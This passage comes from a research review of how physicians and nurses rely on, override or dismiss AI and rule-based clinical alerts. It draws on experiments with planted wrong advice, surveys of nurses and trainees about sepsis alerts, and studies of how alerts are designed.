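The published results break down trust by role and experience, but not acceptance. Physicians' trust ratings were 0.24 points higher than nurses' on a seven-point scale, but with only nine physicians, the confidence interval runs from −0.54 to 1.03. Average trust was almost the same among participants with more and less than ten years of experience. In an exploratory analysis, however, wrong recommendations lowered trust by 0.7 points more in the more experienced group. This does not show that the more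 experienced group was better at rejecting wrong recommendations, because participants as a whole also trusted wrong recommendations less and still accepted half of them.

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run between June and September 2023, in which 223 dermatologists rated 24 sets of skin lesion images from benign to malignant. After each rating, they saw the AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers made the AI wrong in five of the 24 cases and told the dermatologists that it was about 80% accurate.

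Dermatologists switched to the right answer in only 10% of the cases where they had started with the wrong one and the AI was right. They switched to the wrong answer in 14% of the cases where they had started with the right one and the AI was wrong. These switches show no sign that they could tell correct advice from wrong advice, although across all cases they moved their ratings slightly further towards correct advice. The scoring made dismissal look more common than it was, because ratings near the middle of the scale counted as wrong. A dermatologist who moved halfway towards correct advice could still appear to have ignored it.

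Küper and colleagues also recorded each dermatologist's first answer, while Choudhury and colleagues did not ask for one, so a nurse who accepted a wrong diagnosis may have been about to make the same mistake. Final answers alone could suggest heavy over-reliance among the dermatologists, who ended with a wrong answer in 56% of the cases where the AI was wrong. In most of those cases, however, they had been wrong before seeing the advice, and they changed from right to wrong in only 82 of 1,115 cases (7%).

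*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) measured how often physicians make the same wrong diagnosis as an AI without seeing its suggestion. When the software generated a wrong suggestion but did not show it, physicians gave the same diagnosis in 19 of 47 cases (40%). When the wrong suggestion was displayed, they did so in 29 of 51 cases (57%). The 17-point difference is a better estimate of the AI's influence than the 57% alone, but it could be due to chance (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19).

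### Junior and senior readers of breast images

The best evidence that experience protects against wrong advice comes from breast imaging. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A purported AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

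*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents on 15 invented cases. Ten residents were in their first three years of training and ten in their fourth or fifth. They read text descriptions instead of images, along with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. About half of the estimates were wrong.

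The table shows how accurately the radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories and how accurately the residents chose the next step, such as a biopsy.

| Group | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |
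| Residents in years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32.0 |
| Residents in years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1.4 |

The very experienced radiologists lost less accuracy than the others when the suggestions were wrong, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The readers had suggestions for all 50 mammograms, so the experiment did not measure each group's accuracy without them.

Wrong advice from the AI seemed to affect senior residents very little. For cancers that the AI rated too low, junior residents chose the correct next step 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the AI was right, while senior residents did no worse with wrong advice. But every senior resident had also completed a rotation in breast imaging, so the effect of years of training can't be separated from that of practice at this particular task. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also counted any match with a wrong suggestion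 as automation bias. Some of those matches were probably due to lack of skill, since even with correct advice, junior residents put only 44% of the malignant cases in the right BI-RADS group.

A newer mammography experiment includes the missing unaided reading. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* (2026), six radiologists read 200 examinations first alone, then with AI advice, then with advice and a heatmap explaining it. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, an error that is harder to notice than an implausible diagnosis. But there were only two radiologists at each of three experience levels, so one person's habits could produce any difference between the groups.

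### Specialists and other physicians

Comparing specialties tests skill at a task more directly than comparing years in practice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who also read chest X-rays but have less training in it. The advice was wrong for two of the X-rays. Humans wrote all of it, but the researchers attributed it to an AI for some participants and to a named, experienced radiologist for others.

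When the advice was wrong, radiologists were right more often than internists and emergency physicians. Among the internists and emergency physicians, 42% gave a wrong diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice, compared with 28% of radiologists. The published shares imply that radiologists were wrong in about 50% of cases with wrong advice and the others in about 62%. Radiologists did better in these cases mainly because they did better overall. Their accuracy was 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice, about the same as the 38-point difference for the others.

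Gaube and colleagues call physicians who were wrong in both cases "susceptible", but two cases are too few to identify a susceptible person. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of being wrong in each case, 25% would be wrong twice and 25% would be right twice. The observed figure was 28% for each group. Years of experience and the other personal characteristics they measured did not predict who was susceptible, which is unsurprising given how close these figures are to chance. Radiologists with more years of experience did, however, have higher diagnostic accuracy.

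The radiologists also rated advice lower in quality when it was labeled as coming from AI, but the label did not significantly affect their diagnoses. Distrust of AI reported in a survey may therefore be a poor predictor of how often a specialist will override it.

Expertise can also make clinicians more likely to dismiss correct advice. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied 22 endoscopists who watched videos of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The researchers did not plant the AI's errors. The published counts include the outcomes of cases in which only the endoscopist or only the AI was right.

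| | Kept the right answer when the AI was wrong | Kept the wrong answer when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 experts | 13 of 18 (72%) | 41 of 57 (72%) |
| 18 non-experts | 37 of 52 (71%) | 113 of 183 (62%) |

Experts kept their own answer equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. They were no less likely than non-experts to over-rely on the AI and slightly more likely to ignore good advice. There were only four experts, but the result fits the theory that a general readiness to dismiss advice is separate from the ability to tell good advice from bad.

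Professors also rejected more AI advice than residents did in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), in which clinicians diagnosed images of the eardrum before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. When the AI's diagnosis differed from their own, professors rejected it in 34% of cases, senior residents in 16% and junior residents in 20%. The final diagnosis was right after 42% of the professors' rejections, 47% of the senior residents' and 17% of the junior residents' (8 of 48). Professors were better than junior residents at choosing what to reject, but no better than senior residents, and most of their rejections still ended in a wrong diagnosis.

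### Why experience did not predict who gained from AI

These results seem to conflict with the largest of the radiology experiments. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analyzed 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without a real AI model. AI assistance reduced some radiologists' average error by as much as 1.4 points and increased others' by as much as 1.3, on a scale from 0 to 100.

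Years of experience, specialization in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists improved. A model combining all three split the radiologists into a group predicted to benefit more, which improved by 0.07 points, and a group predicted to benefit less, which improved by 0.09. A perfect predictor would have separated the half that improved by 0.47 points from the half that got worse by 0.36.

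Even radiologists' accuracy without AI poorly predicted how much AI helped them, which surprised many readers who expected weak radiologists to gain most. Yu and colleagues show how easily a study can produce the expected result by accident. A radiologist who makes an unlucky mistake on an X-ray when working alone will probably do better on it the second time, with or without useful help. If researchers use the same cases to measure skill and improvement, unlucky radiologists will look both weak and greatly helped by AI. Yu and colleagues found a strong link between low skill and improvement when they analyzed their data this way, but it was no longer statistically significant when they measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another.

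Much of the conflict between Yu and colleagues and Dratsch and colleagues disappears because they measured different outcomes. Dratsch and colleagues compared accuracy under correct and wrong suggestions, while Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of an AI that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. For example, if an AI is right in 80% of cases, a junior radiologist who gains 10 points of accuracy when it is right and loses 30 when it is wrong has a net gain of 2 points (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30). A senior radiologist who gains 5 and loses 10 has the same net gain (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10). In this example, seniority would reduce the harm from wrong advice, as it did in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, but would not predict who benefits overall.

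The type of error could also matter. Dratsch and colleagues planted errors after ten correct suggestions had built up the AI's credibility, whereas Yu and colleagues used a real model's errors and showed radiologists examples of its predictions beforehand. In Yu and colleagues' study, assistance helped less when the AI's errors were larger.

Reviews of the wider literature also report mixed results. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025) found 11 studies of whether expertise affects what clinicians do with AI advice. Experts agreed with the AI less often than novices in four of them, and the other seven showed no clear relationship. Nine other results showed similar improvements in performance for experts and non-experts, six showed larger gains for non-experts, and two showed larger gains for experts. These counts are hard to interpret because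 some studies defined "expert" by years in practice and others by level of training.

### Seniority, skill and familiarity with the tool

Studies often use "experience" to mean years in practice, skill at a task or familiarity with an AI tool, although each could affect overrides differently. A physician can have practiced for 30 years but rarely read a mammogram and never used an AI tool. Years in practice bring authority and settled habits. Skill at a task gives a clinician better grounds for disagreeing with advice. A clinician who uses a tool regularly can learn when it tends to fail.

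| Study | What it compared | What this measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhury and colleagues | More or less than 10 years' experience | Seniority | No difference in average trust |
| Küper and colleagues | Years in dermatology | Seniority | Slightly less reliance with more years |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Experience level of radiologists | Seniority and probably skill | Wrong advice did less harm to the most experienced |
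| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Year of training, with or without a breast rotation | Seniority and task training together | Wrong advice harmed only junior residents |
| Gaube and colleagues | Radiologists and other physicians | Skill | Radiologists more accurate, but similar losses from wrong advice |
| Roser and colleagues | Experts and non-experts in Barrett's esophagus | Skill and seniority | Similar over-reliance |
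| Yu and colleagues | Years, specialty, unaided accuracy, use of AI tools | All three, separately | None predicted the benefit from AI |

Seniority alone has the weakest support as an explanation for how much clinicians rely on AI advice. The dermatologists with more years of experience trusted the AI slightly less, but the resulting effect on reliance was tiny. Twenty additional years would reduce the weight they gave the advice by about 0.02, on a scale where 1 means adopting it completely. Years of experience were also a poor guide to skill. Without help, dermatologists with up to five years of experience classified 63.5% of the lesions correctly, compared with 64.1% for those with more than five years.

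There is better evidence that skill at the task protects clinicians against wrong advice, though it does so partly because skilled clinicians more often know the answer already. Skill does not reliably improve their use of correct advice. The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues likewise found no systematic difference between high and low performers.

Familiarity is the least studied of the three. Yu and colleagues asked radiologists whether they had used AI tools before, but prior use doesn't show that they knew the faults of the tool being tested. Küper and colleagues measured how much participants liked technology and how confident they were in using it, and neither predicted reliance. In the hospital records of TREWS, by contrast, providers who had recently used that alert were less likely to dismiss it wrongly. An experiment would need to follow people over weeks of use to test whether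 this kind of familiarity improves discernment.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate language model output critically. One group received ordinary advice from ChatGPT-4o on six cases, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Because everyone took the course, the trial can test whether errors mislead trained physicians but not whether the training helps.

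Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, studied familiarity differently, by giving 372 Danish primary care physicians diagnostic information about urinary tract infections, presented either as an AI prediction or as the result of a common dipstick test. Both were equally accurate, so any difference in how physicians used them would come from the source. A hospital could use a similar design to compare a new machine-learning alert with a rule its staff already know.

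### From the experiment to the ward

Advice in these experiments was correct far more often than most hospital alerts are. It was correct 48% of the time in the study by Choudhury and colleagues, 70% in the main set of mammograms, 75% in the study by Gaube and colleagues and 79% in the experiment with dermatologists. Epic's sepsis model had a PPV of 13% to 26% at the four health systems studied by Wong and colleagues. Clinicians would be right to dismiss a much larger share of such alerts, so the acceptance rates in these experiments can't be used to estimate acceptance on a ward. The dermatologists also knew roughly how accurate their AI was, and Choudhury's participants learned after each case whether it had been right, whereas a nurse who dismisses a sepsis alert may never learn whether it was correct.

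The order of events also matters. A drug alert appears after the prescriber has chosen a drug, which resembles the dermatology experiment, where participants decided first and then changed little. A triage recommendation that appears before the nurse has chosen a level is closer to the experiments by Choudhury and Dratsch, where acceptance was much higher. The order may partly explain why override rates are high for drug alerts while the worry in triage is automation bias, although no experiment here varied the order while keeping the task the same.

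Hospital alerts are also silent for most patients, whereas most of these experiments gave advice on every case. This difference matters because clinicians can miss problems that the AI doesn't flag. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes a University of Nottingham eye-tracking study in which ten readers interpreted mammograms alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. They also looked at these images slightly less intently when using the AI.

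Readers missed cancers that the AI had not marked, but its false marks did not lead them to flag more healthy breasts. Of the healthy breasts that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and only 21% without it. The marks carried scores, which may have reassured readers when they were low, as in one example where they were 10% and 35%. The test set contained only 14 cases of each kind, and the report gives no results by seniority.

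Participants in these experiments were not caring for several patients at once, and their mistakes could not hurt a patient. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up by Gaube's team, notes that this may have changed how much physicians relied on the advice. It is unclear whether they relied on it more or less than they would on a ward. People may check advice less carefully when nothing is at stake, or they may accept more of it on a ward because ignoring a correct warning could bring blame.

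These experiments put participants under little or no time pressure. Half of Choudhury's participants had 45 seconds per case, and they accepted 51% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 49% among those without a limit, although the two groups also saw different cases. Participants in all of these experiments saw far fewer cases than a study of alert fatigue would need.

Physical simulations come closer to real work. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), 38 physicians each spent about an hour in a simulated intensive care unit. Half had more than five years of experience. Clinicians in such settings can also do more than answer yes or no. Intensive care clinicians who think aloud while using AI advice often accept part of a recommendation or delay acting on it.

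The experiments provide the least evidence about differences between professions. Most included only physicians, and none included pharmacists. Choudhury and colleagues included both nurses and physicians, but asked all of them to judge diagnoses and treatment recommendations. On a ward, a nurse more often decides whether to call a physician about an alert, and the physician who gets the call already knows that a colleague thought the alert worth passing on.

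## What clinicians say about why they override

Experiments show how often clinicians accept wrong advice but seldom show why, so researchers have also surveyed and interviewed clinicians and listened to them think aloud while using AI advice. Most of this research covers machine-learning tools for sepsis or patient deterioration and uses data from 2018 to 2026. Clinicians complain mostly about alerts that are wrong or repeat what they already know, and they often trust what they see at the bedside more than a score. Some also describe pressure from colleagues or hospital policy to act on alerts they doubted.

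### Strain and intended overrides among Romanian nurses

*Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (Clej, Fizedean and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara between January and March 2025. The hospital was gradually introducing AI tools that scored patients' risk of deterioration, reordered nurses' task lists and suggested text for their notes. Nurses read eight short scenarios, such as a risk score flagging a stable patient, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to override, dismiss or modify the recommendation. The average total was 14.3 out of 40, or about 1.8 per scenario, so nurses on average considered an override unlikely.

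Clej and colleagues sorted the nurses into three profiles using six scores: alert fatigue, moral distress, mental workload, sleep problems, resilience and psychological safety (how free nurses felt to speak up in their team). None of these scores measures trust. The researchers named the profiles "over-trusting" (26.8% of nurses), "balanced" (41.0%) and "resistant" (32.2%) only after seeing that the most strained nurses also had the strongest intention to override. The "over-trusting" nurses were therefore those who reported little strain and good support, and nothing in the survey shows that they accepted wrong advice.

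Alert fatigue was the strongest correlate of intended overrides, followed by moral distress, the strain of feeling unable to do what one believes is right. After adjustment, nurses who scored five points higher on the 12-to-60 fatigue scale scored about 1.6 points higher on intended overrides.

Part of the link between fatigue and overriding may come from overlap in the questions. One item on the fatigue scale was "I find myself dismissing on-screen alerts without fully reading them", and a nurse who agrees with that will probably also expect to override alerts. The strength of the link is also uncertain, because the published correlation is 0.38, but the average override scores of nurses with low, medium and high fatigue (9.4, 13.7 and 18.9) imply a correlation of about 0.6.

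Age and education had no independent association with intended overrides. In their methods section, Clej and colleagues list years of experience among the factors they adjusted for, but it is not among the 11 predictors in their regression table. The reported test statistics also match a model with 11 predictors. The survey therefore does not show whether experience matters. Age is only a rough substitute for experience, since some nurses enter the profession late.

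The survey measured intentions at one moment, and the hospital had no override logs to compare them with. Fatigue could make nurses want to override alerts, but nurses who already distrust alerts could also find them more tiring. Only 47 of the 239 nurses had received formal training on any of the tools, so some may have answered from a general attitude to AI.

### Two surveys about sepsis alerts

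In a San Diego survey between May and September 2023, less experienced staff found the COMPOSER sepsis alert more useful than more experienced staff did. The preprint *Quantifying Healthcare Provider Perceptions of a Novel Deep Learning Algorithm* (Ramesh, Boussina and colleagues, 2024) is based on 114 responses from emergency staff who had just cared for a patient with an alert. Nurses received the alert itself, while physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants saw a flag on the department's tracking board. Physicians gave 76 of the responses, including 49 from trainees, and nurses gave 34.

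| Question | Nurses compared with physicians and advanced practice providers | Up to 5 years' experience compared with 6 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected sepsis before the alert | Nurses more often (p = 0.007) | No clear difference (p = 0.88) |
| Alert changed their expectation of sepsis | No clear difference (p = 0.95) | Less experienced staff more often (p = 0.021) |
| Alert was useful for this patient | No clear difference (p = 0.45) | Less experienced staff more often (p = 0.016) |

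Ramesh and colleagues conclude that nurses saw more benefit in the alert, but their comparison by role doesn't support this. The finding that experienced staff found the alert less useful is better supported. The two experience groups were about equally likely to have suspected sepsis before the alert, so earlier recognition probably doesn't explain the difference.

Among physicians with up to five years' experience, 14% said the alert had changed how they managed the patient, compared with none of the more experienced physicians. There were only 76 physician responses, so the 14% represents at most ten people, and the difference is barely significant (p = 0.048). The same person may also have answered more than once.

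Trainees at Penn State's main teaching hospital were much less positive about a rule-based sepsis alert, which popped up whenever a clinician opened the chart of an adult who met fixed criteria. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) reports that in a March 2022 survey, 62 of the 80 respondents who knew the alert (78%) called it unhelpful.

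Only 92 of the hospital's 673 trainees (13.7%) responded, and annoyed trainees may have been more willing to answer. The 62 critics make up about 9% of all trainees. The survey recorded each respondent's year of training but did not compare opinions by seniority.

The trainees' reasons are more informative than the percentages. Sixty-seven respondents found the alert, or the treatment guide linked to it, unhelpful. They could choose several explanations:

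- the alert appeared for patients who did not have sepsis (75%)
- the patient was already receiving treatment (69%)
- the alert appeared too often (67%)
- it interrupted them at the wrong moment, when they opened the chart (51%)

The first complaint is plausible. Henry and colleagues cite evaluations of similar criteria at other hospitals in which fewer than 20% of patients with an alert had sepsis. Some trainees also heard about the same alert twice. Among those who knew about the alert, a third said nurses had also contacted them about it. Suppressing the alert would have avoided some of this repetition, but 45% of the trainees who knew about the alert did not know how to do so.

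Most of the physicians who answered the San Diego survey were also trainees, so being junior does not by itself make a clinician welcome sepsis alerts. The two surveys differ in too many other ways to show that machine learning caused the difference in responses. For example, San Diego's physicians saw a flag on a board, while Penn State's trainees had to deal with a pop-up.

### Ignoring, negotiating, considering and trusting

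Clinicians often accept part of a recommendation, which a survey question about "overriding" would miss. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) listened to 24 intensive care clinicians think aloud while treating four simulated patients with sepsis, based on data from real cases. For three of them, the clinicians saw a machine-learning model's advice on intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The clinicians expected this advice, and it did not interrupt their work as an alert would.

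The researchers chose moments when the model's advice differed from what most clinicians had done for similar patients. No one knew for certain which treatment was right, so the study describes how clinicians used the advice, not how well they judged it.

| Pattern | Clinicians | How they used the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision from their own assessment |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took some parts of the advice and rejected, changed or delayed others |
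| Consider | 3 | Followed the advice fully for some patients and rejected it for others |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time |

Clinicians who ignored the advice were usually confident before they saw it. One said the patient needed fluids first because she was young, had no heart problems and had lost a lot of fluid. Some said the advice made them doubt their decision, although they did not change it.

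Clinicians who negotiated judged each part of the recommendation separately. One physician agreed with the suggested vasopressor in principle but wanted to give fluids first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. Another accepted the overall plan and was glad to follow the model's recommendation on the amount of fluid. Clinicians who negotiated were more willing to accept unexpected advice for patients who seemed stable.

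Many objections concerned information the model lacked. Eleven clinicians wanted a further bedside assessment, such as raising the patient's legs to see whether fluids would help. Eight expected the model to follow sepsis guidelines, which usually recommend fluids before vasopressors, and distrusted it when it did not. Five clinicians, most of them experienced, judged the advice against their own practice. They assumed the model had learned from less skilled colleagues, so they could dismiss even advice that matched common practice.

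The four patterns did not follow seniority. Both clinicians who trusted the advice were attending physicians, the most senior group, but so were five of the seven who ignored it. Because 15 of the 24 participants were attendings, two participants picked at random would both be attendings 38% of the time. A study this small can show that senior physicians do not all respond alike, but it could easily miss a moderate effect of seniority.

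### How clinicians come to trust an alert

Physicians and nurses who used the TREWS sepsis system also gave priority to their own bedside assessments. Henry and colleagues interviewed them between October 2018 and April 2019. Clinicians called the system a "second pair of eyes" that drew their attention to a patient, but physicians said they relied on their own judgment when they disagreed with it. One emergency physician explained that the system "can't help you with what it can't see".

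Clinicians are harder to persuade when an alert arrives before the patient looks ill, because they have nothing to check it against. At this hospital, the developers therefore made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting anyone, although this meant less early warning. Clinicians said they might act on an alert before symptoms appeared if a clinical trial supported doing so, or if they had once dismissed an alert for a patient who turned out to have sepsis.

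In TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage*, Ken Shanahan, a senior manager at UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts, describes a nurse who disagreed with KATE about how ill a patient was. KATE is a machine-learning tool for emergency triage that the hospital began testing in February 2023. About 20 minutes after the disagreement, Shanahan says, the patient had a seizure, and the nurse concluded that KATE had detected something the nurse had missed. He says the episode won the nurses over.

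One such case is weak evidence that KATE is accurate, since it may have rated the patient as urgent for reasons unrelated to the seizure. Correct overrides are also less memorable, because nothing happens to the patient. Clinicians who learn from memorable misses could come to trust an alert more than its accuracy warrants, particularly if no one tells them how often their overrides were right.

Clinicians in the TREWS interviews also trusted the system because colleagues or department heads had recommended it, or because they knew how its developers had tested it. They did not think understanding the calculation behind an alert would change their decisions. These views come from 20 people at one hospital where the alert was popular, and one researcher was affiliated with Bayesian Health, which licensed TREWS.

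*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, 2026) reanalyzed Dutch interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output within their usual work, while the experts emphasized technical features and performance figures. What clinicians needed to know also varied with their role and setting. For example, a nurse deciding whether to call a physician needs to know how urgent an alert is, while the physician needs to know whether it supports giving a particular drug. Eight clinicians are too few to establish what each profession needs.

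### Authority and fear of blame

A clinician may follow an alert they don't trust because a senior colleague orders them to. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a case from a few years earlier at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure, and a sepsis alert appeared. The charge nurse supervising the shift told nurse Adam Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not clear the extra fluid, which might end up in her lungs.

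The charge nurse told Hart to give the fluids anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which would raise the patient's blood pressure without adding much fluid. The account comes from Hart, and the hospital declined to comment on the case. The article describes the alert as AI-generated but does not name the product.

The alert may have been correct, since the patient could have had sepsis as well as kidney failure. Hart objected to the treatment that the protocol and the charge nurse required. A log that recorded only the charge nurse's response could show the alert as accepted and omit Hart's refusal. Hart had to defy a superior to refuse the treatment, while the physician could change it immediately. If nurses override fewer alerts than physicians do, this difference in authority may be part of the reason.

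Hospital policy can have the same effect. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that staff must check every alert from a central monitoring team, although he estimates that about half are false. A high response rate on his ward would reflect this policy rather than trust in the alerts. Kaiser Permanente replied that its tools support clinicians and that care teams make the decisions.

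Fear of blame can encourage clinicians to follow alerts when overriding one is harder to defend than wrongly following one. If a patient deteriorates after an override, the record shows who dismissed the warning, whereas a nurse who follows a false alert can point to the protocol. But that defense is not secure. According to HIT Consultant (2026), a think tank convened by the American Nurses Association in April 2026 found it dangerously unclear how liability is divided between nurse, hospital and developer. Nurses' licenses could be at risk when AI-influenced care goes wrong. Clinicians in Mingels's study also reported little legal or organizational support for dealing with AI errors.

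Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, likewise found no clear answer about who is responsible when AI tools fail. Their evidence comes from focus groups with 16 US nurses and a workshop with about 60, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026). All the nurses belonged to a union that has criticized hospitals' use of AI, and Wells and Park acknowledge that they cannot tell how common the nurses' experiences are.

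Experienced nurses at UMass Memorial asked about liability before they used KATE. Managers worked with the nurses' union to assure them that they would have the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding the tool, according to TechTarget. The assurance removes one reason to follow a recommendation they disagree with, but it cannot bind a court or licensing board. The hospital has not reported whether nurses overrode KATE more often as a result.

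Only 38% of the 202 nurses Black Book Research polled in August 2026 felt safe overriding the AI in their hospitals, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*. The article doesn't explain how Black Book chose the nurses or how many declined to answer, so the figure may not represent nurses in general. The poll also covered staffing software and tools that write notes, and a nurse might feel safe correcting a note but not dismissing a sepsis alert.

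In the Romanian survey, nurses who felt less free to speak up intended to override AI more often, which seems to contradict the idea that fear leads to compliance. Both could be true, because a nurse who fears blame might obey a charge nurse's spoken instructions but quietly dismiss alerts, which is usually private. Poorly run wards may also have both more irrelevant alerts and less open teams. The survey cannot separate these explanations because its scenarios did not vary who would see the override or who had given the order.

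### Differences between stated reasons and recorded responses

COMPOSER alerts appear far more influential in the records than in physicians' reports. Nurses chose to notify a physician for about 55% of alerts in the earlier log, but in the survey by Ramesh and colleagues, at most 14% of physicians in either experience group said the alert had changed their management. The survey took place in later months and included only staff who chose to answer. Many of the nurses' notifications may also have changed nothing, because the physician already knew or disagreed.

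Physicians may also underestimate how much an alert affects them. In the TREWS interviews, they agreed that an alert might make them think of another diagnosis but did not describe this as being swayed. A physician prompted in this way could order a test and sincerely report that the decision was entirely their own.

Agreement with AI advice can overstate its influence. In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, clinicians chose the treatment the model recommended about 42% of the time when they saw its advice and 33% of the time when they didn't. A log would count every match as an acceptance. Adding explanations led clinicians to rate the advice as more useful but barely changed how often they agreed with it.

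The available buttons also may not include a clinician's real reason. At Penn State, a trainee could record that the patient had a non-infectious condition, had just had surgery or was about to receive comfort care. There was no button for "already being treated", although 69% of the critics gave this as a reason the tools were unhelpful. A trainee whose patient was already being treated had to close the alert without giving a reason or pick a wrong one. Anyone who later analyzed the log could mistake a sensible dismissal for carelessness.

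Clinicians may also fail to notice or mention some of the conditions that affect their responses. In the TREWS records, providers dismissed more correct alerts between 3 p.m. and 7 a.m., but time of day was not a main theme of the interviews. Clinicians explaining an evening override are more likely to describe the patient than the hour, even if they would have judged the same patient differently in the morning.

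Override logs don't capture every way clinicians avoid alerts. In the Black Book poll, 49% of nurses said they used workarounds to reduce alerts, and 52% had changed when they documented care or the order in which they gave it to avoid negative flags. If a nurse delays entering a measurement so that no alert appears, the log contains no override. A ward where many nurses do this could have a lower override rate than one where nurses openly dismiss the same alerts, but its patients' records would be less up to date.

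Researchers could examine these differences by asking clinicians for their reasons shortly after an alert and matching the answers to the log. Ramesh and colleagues came close to this by contacting staff about particular patients, but they collected no identifying information, so they could not compare each person's answers with what that person had clicked.

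## Tests of alert designs for different users

If clinicians override alerts for being irrelevant, badly timed or sent to the wrong person, better design should help. In *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019) reviewed 39 studies, published between 2007 and 2017, of generally rule-based medication alerts. They counted an alert as accepted only if the prescriber changed the prescription, not if the prescriber said "will monitor" or clicked an acknowledgement.

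The studies covered 42 designs, and most (83%) interrupted the prescriber with a pop-up. Prescribers accepted these alerts least often. Hospitals had tried four main alternatives:

- Tiered alerts show how risky an override would be, and some systems interrupt only for the highest tier.
- Shortcuts offer the usual correction in one click, such as cutting a 50 mg dose to 25 mg, so the prescriber need not abandon the order.
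- Required reasons make the prescriber choose or type a justification before dismissing the alert.
- Role-tailored alerts go to the profession best placed to handle them. For example, a pharmacist receives the alert and contacts the prescriber if it matters.

Only role tailoring appeared to increase acceptance. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (2019), a US government summary of the review, calls it the most successful method. But only four studies in the main comparison sent alerts to pharmacists, and those alerts covered topics such as antibiotic use and doses for patients with poor kidney function. Prescribers might accept advice on these topics more readily from any source.

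### Why the acceptance rates could not be pooled

Some studies measured acceptance by counting clicks on a button in the pop-up that changed or cancelled the order. Others searched the patient's chart for a change, which also captures a dose that the prescriber reduced later or after a call from a pharmacist. Three studies used both methods on the same alerts.

| Study | Acceptance from clicks | Acceptance from charts |
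|---|---|---|
| Woods and colleagues | 26% | 41% |
| Slight and colleagues | 40% | 66% |
| McCoy and colleagues | 18% | 47% |

Acceptance rates measured from charts were, on average, almost twice those measured from clicks on pop-up alerts. Researchers can measure a prescriber's response to a pharmacist's call only from the chart, so comparing it with clicks on a pop-up would make the call seem more effective even if both worked equally well. Hussain and colleagues therefore compared designs only across the 22 studies that used charts.

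A pharmacist who screens alerts changes which ones reach the prescriber, which makes acceptance rates with and without screening hard to compare. Suppose a system issues 100 alerts, of which 10 are correct, and prescribers accept 90% of correct alerts and 10% of false ones. They will accept 18 of the 100. If a pharmacist first removes 80% of the false alerts and, by mistake, one correct alert, prescribers will receive 27 alerts, 9 of them correct, and accept about 10. The acceptance rate rises from 18% to 37%, although prescribers are just as likely as before to accept a correct or a false alert, and they act on slightly fewer correct alerts (8.1 instead of 9 on average). The screening may still be worthwhile because it spares prescribers 73 interruptions, but the acceptance rate alone is not enough to judge that.

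Hussain and colleagues offer other explanations for the pharmacists' success. Advice from a colleague may be more tactful than a pop-up, prescribers may benefit from delegating the check, and software has difficulty identifying which alerts are relevant to a particular patient.

### Which cause of overriding each design addresses

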